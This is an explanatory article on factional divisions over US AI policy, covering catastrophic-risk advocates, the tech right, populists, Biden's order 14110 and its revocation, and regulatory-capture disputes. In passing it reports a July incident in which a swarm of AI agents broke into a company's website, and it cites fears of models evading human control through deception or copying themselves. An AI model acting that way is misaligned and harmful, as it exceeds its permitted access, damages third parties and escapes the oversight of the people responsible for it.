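# Partisan and factional divisions over AI policy within governments and political parties

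## Who are the camps in AI politics, and what do they disagree about?

AI policy is the set of laws, orders and spending decisions through which governments promote, steer or restrict artificial intelligence. In the United States it grew from a specialist subject into an election issue between 2023 and 2026, and neither party has a single position on it. Republicans in Congress disagree about whether states may regulate AI. Democrats disagree about whether to halt construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Officials around President Donald Trump disagree about how much checking new models need. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the broadcaster NPR, describes many competing ideologies rather than two sides.

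Some of the cooperation between the parties is older than the AI boom. A history of technology politics in Lawfare traces it to the rise of populism on both left and right, when the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar worked with the Republican Josh Hawley on antitrust, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal worked with the Republican Marsha Blackburn on children's safety online.

A party runs candidates for office under a common name, but its members may disagree about AI. For example, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on data centers, while state Senator Kristen Gonzalez, also a Democrat, had argued for a three-year pause, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*. A faction is a group within a party or government that shares aims on an issue and works together to achieve them. Progressives, the left wing of the Democratic Party, are a faction that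 favors strong limits on AI companies and has its own caucus in the House of Representatives.

In 2025, otherwise separate groups formed a temporary coalition against a proposed federal ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. It included Hawley and 17 Republican governors. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes the governors' letter to congressional leaders. When the fight resumed later that year, Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* described the opposition as stretching from Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

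A policy network, which is harder to see, consists of government bodies and outside organizations that keep exchanging information and drafts, often outside electoral politics. School guidance on AI comes from one such network. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found that, apart from government agencies and laws, state documents most often cite three linked nonprofits: TeachAI, Code.org and Digital Promise. Wyoming copied the template from their joint toolkit word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it.

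A camp is looser than any of these. People in the same camp hold a similar view of AI, whether or not they share a party or ever work together.

### The questions in dispute

Most of the disagreement is over six questions. One is whether the government should make developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) disclose their safety practices, admit outside auditors, or get approval before release. Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, told Fox News that a process like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines might be necessary. The Civitas Institute took the remark as a sign that the administration was rethinking its earlier push to spread AI everywhere at once.

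The camps also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Under preemption, a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. The bluntest form is a state-law moratorium, which would stop states from enforcing their AI laws for some years. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* concluded that the moratorium before Congress in 2025 would have eliminated nearly all targeted state regulation "and replaced it with nothing."

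Export controls require a license to send chips, models or other technology abroad, and the camps disagree about which chips Chinese buyers should be allowed to have. Supporters of sales hope to keep foreign customers dependent on American technology, while opponents think the American lead in computing power is the one to protect.

The argument over data centers is about electricity bills, water, land, and whether a town or state may stop construction. A data center moratorium would temporarily stop construction and is unrelated to the moratorium on state AI laws.

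AI's effect on jobs has drawn more anger than policy proposals. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) reported that Meta was cutting 10 percent of its workers and that American tech jobs fell by about 150,000 from 2022 through 2025. That figure does not separate AI from other causes, but the cuts feed the belief that AI is to blame. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls the populist right's labor proposals vague.

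The remaining question is how to regulate children's use of chatbots. Legislators are weighing age checks, limits on how chatbots may interact with minors, and a legal duty of care for chatbot companies.

### Who can decide what

A president can act fastest by executive order, a signed directive to the executive branch. A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president voids it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Orders are fragile because a new president can revoke them. George W. Bush revoked a Clinton order on taking office in 2001, Barack Obama reversed the policy again in 2009, and Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a president also cannot use an order to carry out a policy that the law does not otherwise authorize.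 So Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws worked indirectly, by telling the administration to sue states and withhold money from them, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach*. That essay's claim that the order "neutered" the states is too strong, because an order of this kind does not repeal any state law.

Federal agencies apply existing laws through rules, licenses and lawsuits. The Commerce Department, for instance, licenses chip exports. The president chooses the heads of such departments, so a faction that wins an appointment can change policy without a new law.

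A statute lasts longer but takes more steps to enact. Both chambers of Congress must pass it, and opponents in the Senate can filibuster, or prolong debate indefinitely. Ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, most bills face this obstacle at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The Senate set the current threshold in 1975, lowering it from two-thirds of those voting, according to Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster*. If Congress passes the bill, the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

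These procedural hurdles explain some odd choices of bill. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was part of a reconciliation bill, a type of budget legislation that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. After the moratorium failed there, supporters of preemption tried the annual defense bill, which Congress is reluctant to let fail.

*Regulating AI* (2026) describes national AI policy as largely stalled while many states set up committees to study the technology and propose rules. Ideas spread quickly among state legislatures because legislators copy bill language, so a group with a good model bill can shape law in several states without winning votes in Congress. The ACLU (2026) traced this reuse by comparing state bills with model bills from the software company Workday and from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

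A faction can therefore be strong in one place and weak in another. The tech right, made up of investors, executives and officials who want fast AI development and little regulation, has had influence in the White House. It lost the Senate vote on the state-law moratorium 99 to 1, but five months later Trump signed an order that gave it much of what it wanted. Humans First, a conservative group that protests against data centers, says it represents Trump's base, but a source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. Progressives gained ground when Democrats won the House in November 2026, but a progressive bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Even in New York, where Democrats govern, Gonzalez has had to tour the state to press Hochul to sign a data center bill.

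### Six camps

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of the camps. It is a Higher Ground Institute guide by the institute's executive director, Kate Gage, who revised it three days after the midterm elections. It lists six camps: the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists, MAGA populists and pragmatists. (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again," is Trump's movement.) AI safety corresponds roughly to catastrophic-risk advocates, who want policy to keep advanced AI from causing mass harm or human extinction. MAGA populists are the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want AI limited to protect workers, families and communities.

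The table combines Gage's descriptions with positions that prominent members of each camp have taken elsewhere. A dash means only that the question does not help distinguish that camp from the others.

| Camp | Rules for AI companies | State or federal law | Chips and China | Data centers | Jobs and children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Few; rules entrench incumbents | One federal law that overrides the states | Regulation at home helps China | Build | AI will bring abundance |
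| AI safety | Binding rules for frontier developers now; model evaluations | Many advocates fought the state-law moratorium | Stricter export controls (Anthropic) | — | — |
| AI ethics | Protection from bias and discrimination | — | — | — | — |
| AI populists | Antitrust cases and subpoenas; public ownership | Against preemption | A treaty to pause advanced AI (Sanders) | Moratorium, though some members disagree | Job loss as a route to demands about wealth and power |
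| MAGA populists | Limits on large technology companies | Against preemption | No chips for China (Bannon) | Restrict construction | Protect workers; limit minors' access to chatbots |
| Pragmatists | Work on the text of bills | — | — | — | — |

Gage writes from the Democratic side. Higher Ground Labs (2025) launched the Higher Ground Institute to help progressive organizations use new technology, with the stated aim of moving Democratic groups and the progressive movement forward. Gage spent eight years in the Obama administration and co-founded an organization that places designers and technologists with local progressive groups, according to a biography on an *our team* page. This background doesn't make the map wrong, and The American Conservative, from the other side, draws much the same line between the tech right and the populists. The writer Jasmine Sun, in a June 2026 interview with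 Qureshi, also speaks of "AI populists," people who see AI as the latest case of corporate elites gathering power at everyone else's expense. Gage warns against crediting AI-populist money for Republican defeats in a year when Democrats were winning anyway.

Still, neither camp is a faction of one party, and the labels can mislead. Gage's "tech right" includes a political network that has an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, lead the AI safety camp's largest network. That network draws support from Anthropic, which builds frontier models itself.

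The map also leaves out China hawks, the politicians and officials who prioritize denying China advanced technology over commercial sales. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Democratic senator Chris Coons opposed letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Republican senator Jim Banks was urging Trump's officials to be cautious, and Anthropic called for stricter export controls. Those three would fall in different rows of the table or in none.

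Some people also fit into more than one camp. Bannon is a MAGA populist, but the NonZero Newsletter also counts him as a recruit to the AI safety movement. The safety movement has more in common with the tech right than their quarrels suggest. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht calls its members perhaps the most pro-technology of the tech right's opponents. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, often attacked them anyway, which Leicht attributes partly to quarrels within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own political mistakes.

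There is also plenty of disagreement within the camps. In an earlier edition of the guide, Gage separates safety advocates who, like Eliezer Yudkowsky, want AI development shut down from those around Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a large funder. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, was skeptical of AI safety before it came to support the cause. Unions are split too. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centers bring, while a teachers' union helps fund candidates' opponents in the name of AI guardrails. Child-safety groups such as Fairplay want companies to check users' ages, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that this would put an identity checkpoint on the internet.

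Shared vocabulary hides some of these differences. According to Gage, "safety" means preventing extinction to one camp, preventing discrimination to another and protecting children to a third, while the tech right hears it as an excuse for rules that favor established companies. An older essay, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, had already proposed understanding the camps through their language, but it listed only three.

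### Shared demands and shared fears

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of 129 state legislators with four case studies, distinguishes disagreement about what the problem is from disagreement about which policy tools to use. People who agree about either one can still disagree about the other.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Bannon spoke one after the other on September 15, 2026, at a Washington event organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that both men demanded tougher limits on the industry and attacked its billionaires. But they disagree about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, so he may see the race itself as the danger. Bannon wants to "quarantine"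 the whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party and stop the theft of American technology, which makes sense if American AI is a national asset and a large part of the danger is that a rival might get it.

Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged the two men's proposals far apart. They also disagree about who should act. Sanders wants Congress to legislate, while Bannon wants Trump to act alone because legislation would be complicated and slow, according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, a Bloomberg report by Shepard and Birnbaum (2026). Each man prefers the branch of government where he has allies.

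Sanders and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both fear that AI systems will slip out of human control, but they disagree about how to respond. In an essay published just before the event, Amodei pointed to AI's growing ability to improve itself and to a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He promised to slow work on the most advanced systems and asked for laws on transparency and outside audits. Sanders called the slowdown a start, but said a driver heading for a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas," and announced a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities.

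Amodei and Sanders disagree mainly over whether researchers can learn to control such systems while still building them, but more slowly. If they can, audits give them useful time, but otherwise a slower pace only postpones the accident. They also disagree over whom to trust. Amodei's plan lets companies keep much of the control over the pace, while Sanders objects to a handful of very rich people making those decisions. A ban would be very costly for Anthropic, which is a reason to examine Amodei's argument closely but doesn't prove it wrong.

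That September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that Congress might "potentially" need to impose guardrails, but he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "We will lose the race." He might therefore have considered Amodei's proposals, but not Sanders's ban.

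## How did advocates of catastrophic-risk policy gain influence in Washington, and what did they lose in 2025?

Catastrophic-risk advocates had allies working in the White House and the Senate before they had much of a following in either party. Donors, many with ties to effective altruism, made this possible. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many give to global health or animal welfare. Others decided they could help more by working on AI risk, because a catastrophe would be so large and so few people were trying to prevent one.

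The main donor in Washington was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Money, staff and drafts

Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That was nearly all of CSET's funding. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits.

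Matheny then became head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the US government, and Open Philanthropy funded RAND too. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a grant page from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, lists a $10.5 million gift in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He divided it among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new China research center, and a fund for emerging technology research. Open Philanthropy cited Matheny's record on technology and security when explaining a later $2.5 million gift.

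The Horizon Institute for Public Service supplied more junior people. In 2023, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* described how the year-old nonprofit trained fellows with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and helped them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Hosts get a specialist whose salary someone else can pay, and fellows get experience, contacts and often a permanent job. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to advise donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service.

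*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarized Politico's October 2023 investigation of the placements. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just presented a plan to license AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two of the congressional committees that handle AI. Critics feared that the network's interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies.

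Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows could write laws in which their funders had a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the fellows' work to their hosts. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Horizon therefore doesn't look like a disciplined lobby, but a funder can gain influence without giving instructions, by paying for more people who take its preferred subject seriously and can persuade their bosses.

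This network wasn't alone in using this method. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of the chief of staff at Biden's science office. Spending on conventional lobbying was much larger. Lazzaro put federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $69 million in 2022.

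All this preparation might have had little effect without the alarm about AI in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models. Officials who wanted to respond could turn to people who were already working on proposals.

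### What Biden's order required

Biden signed executive order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4, on safety and security, came closest to the advocates' concerns. It applied to "dual-use foundation models," which *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of how a model might do so: by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by automating powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. People who fear human extinction worry most about the last of these.

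Companies developing these models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. By most estimates, no existing model had crossed the higher threshold when Biden signed the order.

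Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster with exactly that capacity would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days if it ran continuously at full speed. Real training is less efficient, so it would take some weeks.

The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. Biden used it only to demand information, and the reporting provisions gave no official the power to block a model. A separate part of the order used emergency economic powers to have the Commerce Department propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Using existing powers let Biden avoid a fight in Congress but left the whole scheme easy to revoke.

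The AI Safety Institute came from a separate decision, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced two days after the order while visiting Britain, which was setting up its own institute. The Commerce Department placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute could test models but not regulate them. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements had no provision for informing the public about the tests and didn't cover every frontier developer.

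### How much was the network's doing?

At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that the organization's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a key executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had worked on section 4 of the order in particular. Republican senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's report in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson had described a smaller role, making initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) included a reply from RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday, who said that RAND's purpose is to do research and share it.

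Both sides therefore agree that RAND contributed to the order but disagree about how much. Without the drafts, it's impossible to tell which provisions the White House would have written anyway. Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. This suggests RAND had influence, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Pirate Wires cites a Brookings finding that the order was the longest ever written, and an order that long will match many people's recommendations.

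The claim that donors dictated policy is an inference from thin evidence. Buchanan helped design Biden's limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. But Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary while he was on loan from CSET, and the federal government reimbursed the university each month. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule, that he had reported only to Biden and Biden's senior aides, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper itself cautioned that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

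Export controls are an especially poor test of the network's power, since China hawks wanted them for their own reasons. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks, a Republican, was so worried about China that he might easily have written the same bill without the fellow.

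Catastrophic risk was also only one of several priorities in Biden's order, and only one of its eight guiding principles covered safety and security. Another promised workers a say through collective bargaining and opposed AI that increased surveillance or made jobs worse. A third committed the administration to equity and civil rights, building on its earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and others dealt with consumers and privacy. The principle on innovation offered industry help with research and skilled immigration, but also promised action against dominant firms that used their control of chips, computing power or data to hold back competitors. Pirate Wires, which is critical of Biden's approach, described the administration as "perpetually of two minds about the AI industry." RAND's reported work was mostly on section 4, so the network may have had a large influence on that section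 and little on the rest.

### What ended, what changed its name and what survived

Republican objections to the order were partly about speech. In his letter, Cruz described it as a continuation of what he called the Biden administration's censorship of social media, and called NIST's safety standards "woke." The order's opening paragraph lists disinformation among AI's harms, but the reporting rules that Cruz found most alarming don't mention it. They cover risks such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves. The catastrophic-risk provisions were probably hurt by being in the same order as goals that Republicans had promised to fight.

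Trump revoked order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) shows that he reported the revocation to Congress in March, citing the laws on emergency powers. Three days after the revocation, he signed a replacement, order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free of ideological bias.

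Because revoking Biden's order didn't automatically undo what agencies had done under it, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required three White House officials to review those actions and identify any that hindered the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind them. One of the three officials was David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto, a venture capitalist and Trump fundraiser. Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that the post didn't require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets, though he had to stay out of matters that could affect them.

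The AI Safety Institute survived the review, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name. Lutnick complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations." CAISI stayed within NIST and could still make voluntary testing agreements with companies. Its new work included evaluating Chinese and other rival systems and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

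Its testing would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." This list broadly retains two of the three dangers in Biden's definition but omits the third, a model's ability to evade human control. The words "such as" leave room for it, but if the government studies only demonstrable risks, fears about future systems will tend to get less attention. The Congressional Research Service later described an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, meaning problems such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks.

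Advocates stressed the continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, that the institute's "core mission" would continue and had bipartisan support. The group hoped to work with Lutnick and so had good reason to emphasize continuity, but the list of duties largely supports its claim.

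They found more to like in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025. It opens with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance," but some of its recommendations resembled those of safety groups. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was to work with frontier developers to evaluate national security risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the call for investment in AI control, reliability, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the institute's Peter Wildeford welcomed the administration's attention to security. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, was enthusiastic about the section on evaluations but warned that the plan's value would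 depend on how agencies carried it out.

| Biden-era measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs and test results | Ended with order 14110 |
| The order's principles on labor, civil rights and consumers | Ended with order 14110 |
| Budget office memos on how agencies use AI | Trump ordered revisions within 60 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Became CAISI, with a narrower idea of risk and new duties |
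| Voluntary testing agreements with companies | Survived as part of CAISI's work |
| National AI Research Resource, a pilot to give researchers computing power and data | Survived |

Some of the surviving programs did better than others. The National Science Foundation is still building up the research resource, and two public universities, in San Diego and Austin, will jointly run a center for it (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). CAISI has struggled. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House.

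The private side of the network carried on. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025 for Matheny to spend at RAND. The advocates kept their researchers and much of the testing infrastructure, but they lost the only federal rule requiring companies to tell the government what they were training, along with the senior officials who had wanted such a rule.

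### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In AI, the argument is that a large laboratory can easily pay for lawyers, audits and test reports but a startup may not be able to, so the large laboratory gains if it can frighten the government into regulating everyone. Cruz made this argument in 2024, writing that Biden's order would "protect powerful and established AI companies." In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed it for the rush of state AI bills.

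Cruz's evidence was mainly personal and financial ties. Matheny was one of the first five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. Tasha McCauley, a former member of OpenAI's board, had a part-time position at RAND. Open Philanthropy funded work at both RAND and Horizon. These ties are real, but Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies." Its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had donated to OpenAI. The stronger point is that Moskovitz stood to profit from Anthropic. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

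Dario Amodei answered Sacks that same month. He said Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies in California's law on frontier AI, which suggests the company wasn't trying to crush startups. Biden's order also spared most startups, because hardly any could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold. A defender of Sacks could reply that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms, and that passing a modest law makes it easier to pass a stricter one later.

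The behavior of the other big companies fits the charge less well. In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to super PACs that would oppose politicians skeptical of AI, Transformer reported. In May 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, joined Sacks in lobbying Trump against an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). If safety rules benefited large AI companies in general, Meta would be unlikely to work so hard to stop them. If the worry is that companies shape policy to suit themselves, lobbying for fewer rules deserves as much suspicion as lobbying for more.

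The narrower claim about Anthropic is plausible, since the company markets itself as the careful laboratory and might find safety rules easier to meet than its rivals do. Outsiders can't determine its motives, but a rule can be a good idea even if a company that supports it would profit.

Critics on the left use some of the same evidence to argue that talk of extinction helps companies avoid regulation by drawing attention away from discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. The investor Roger McNamee told Transformer that companies raised the subject to make their products look revolutionary to people with money. These critics think the fear produces too few of the right rules, whereas Sacks thinks it produces too many rules. The record under Biden partly supports both sides. The fear did lead to a reporting duty in Biden's executive order, but the duty was light, and the order also covered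 labor and civil rights.

### New allies on the right

After January 2025, advocates needed Republican support, and association with effective altruism made it harder to win. Several organizations presented themselves as bipartisan instead. In addition to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Transformer describes two such groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, came from campaign politics.

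Steinhauser traces much of the right's unease to religion. Many evangelicals believe that God made humans in his own image and gave them a special place on Earth, so nothing should supersede them. They can therefore oppose superintelligence without estimating the odds of extinction. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors." Peyton Hornberger, Steinhauser's colleague, divides the movement's concerns into immediate harms and long-term or existential risks. Politicians can take up the immediate harms, above all chatbots that harm children, without taking a position on superintelligence.

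The alliance has limits even among religious people. Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution, but said they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" and didn't want it to slow down. They and campaigners for a pause in AI development could agree on very little besides chatbots.

The new allies had their first success within months, when the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said he had not seen the technology industry suffer such a defeat in recent memory. It is unclear how much credit the safety groups deserve, and the coalition they joined might well have won without them. Bannon and his allies pressured Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, and Hawley and the Republican governors had their own reasons to object.

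It was also a defensive victory. Groups can block a bill they all oppose without agreeing on what to pass instead. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation was hopeful, citing the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes made without consent. But Melania Trump endorsed that law, and it deals with a harm that almost nobody defends. As of July 2026, mandatory federal testing of frontier models existed only in bills and drafts.

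Allies in the MAGA movement haven't given the advocates control of the White House either. By May 2026 much of the movement favored regulating AI, according to Kahn, and Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's advisers were close to adopting several policies like Biden's. Sacks and Zuckerberg then intervened. Defense One (2026) reported that the order Trump signed in June asks companies for 30 days of government access to new models before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, and forbids agencies to require licenses. Participation is voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting rule, which Trump had revoked as too burdensome, was mandatory.

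## What do the different wings of the American right want from AI policy?

The argument over that order was largely among Trump's supporters. On May 18, 2026, more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon, wrote to him asking for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Three days later Trump put off signing the much milder, voluntary order, which Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had lobbied against.

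In August 2026 The American Conservative sorted the right into three camps. Skeptics, who tend to be religious or populist, think rapid deployment of AI brings more dangers than opportunities. Techno-optimists want the country to build and use AI as fast as possible. The third camp, a pro-business middle that includes most elected Republicans, usually sides with the techno-optimists but makes minor concessions, such as asking data centers to pay extra for their power.

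*Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) had counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. The table compares both schemes with a division into five wings.

| Wing | Three camps | Four coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Techno-optimists | Accelerationists |
| Free-market libertarians | No separate camp | A small part of the accelerationists |
| Populist right | Skeptics | Populists |
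| Religious and family conservatives | Skeptics | Pro-family |
| China hawks | No clear place | National security |
| No wing (most elected Republicans) | Pro-business middle | No place |

The three-camp version is better for counting votes in Congress because it includes the many Republicans without firm views on AI. The finer division works better for predicting who would accept a compromise. For example, a national law protecting children from chatbots might satisfy a family conservative, but it wouldn't satisfy a populist worried about jobs.

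### The tech right and the libertarians

The tech right's best-known leaders are venture capitalists. Sacks was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, is a former Democrat who gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after Biden tried to regulate large technology companies.

They argue that if AI can cure terrible diseases, make fusion power work and greatly speed up economic growth, each year of delay means lost lives and income, even though nobody can name the people who would have benefited. They also believe that the United States is in a race with China that could decide who dominates the century, and that a rule that slows only American companies would help China. So they want a federal law that overrides state laws, rapid construction of data centers, and very few restrictions.

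According to Kahn, Sacks also reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would amount to licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. This is a reasonable worry, since making an existing program mandatory is easier than creating one. But rules can also disappear quickly, as Biden's reporting requirement did on Trump's first day.

Sacks is less convincing about his opponents. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning people against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Donors have spent heavily on AI safety, but someone who opposes a data center next door may just be worried about noise or electricity bills.

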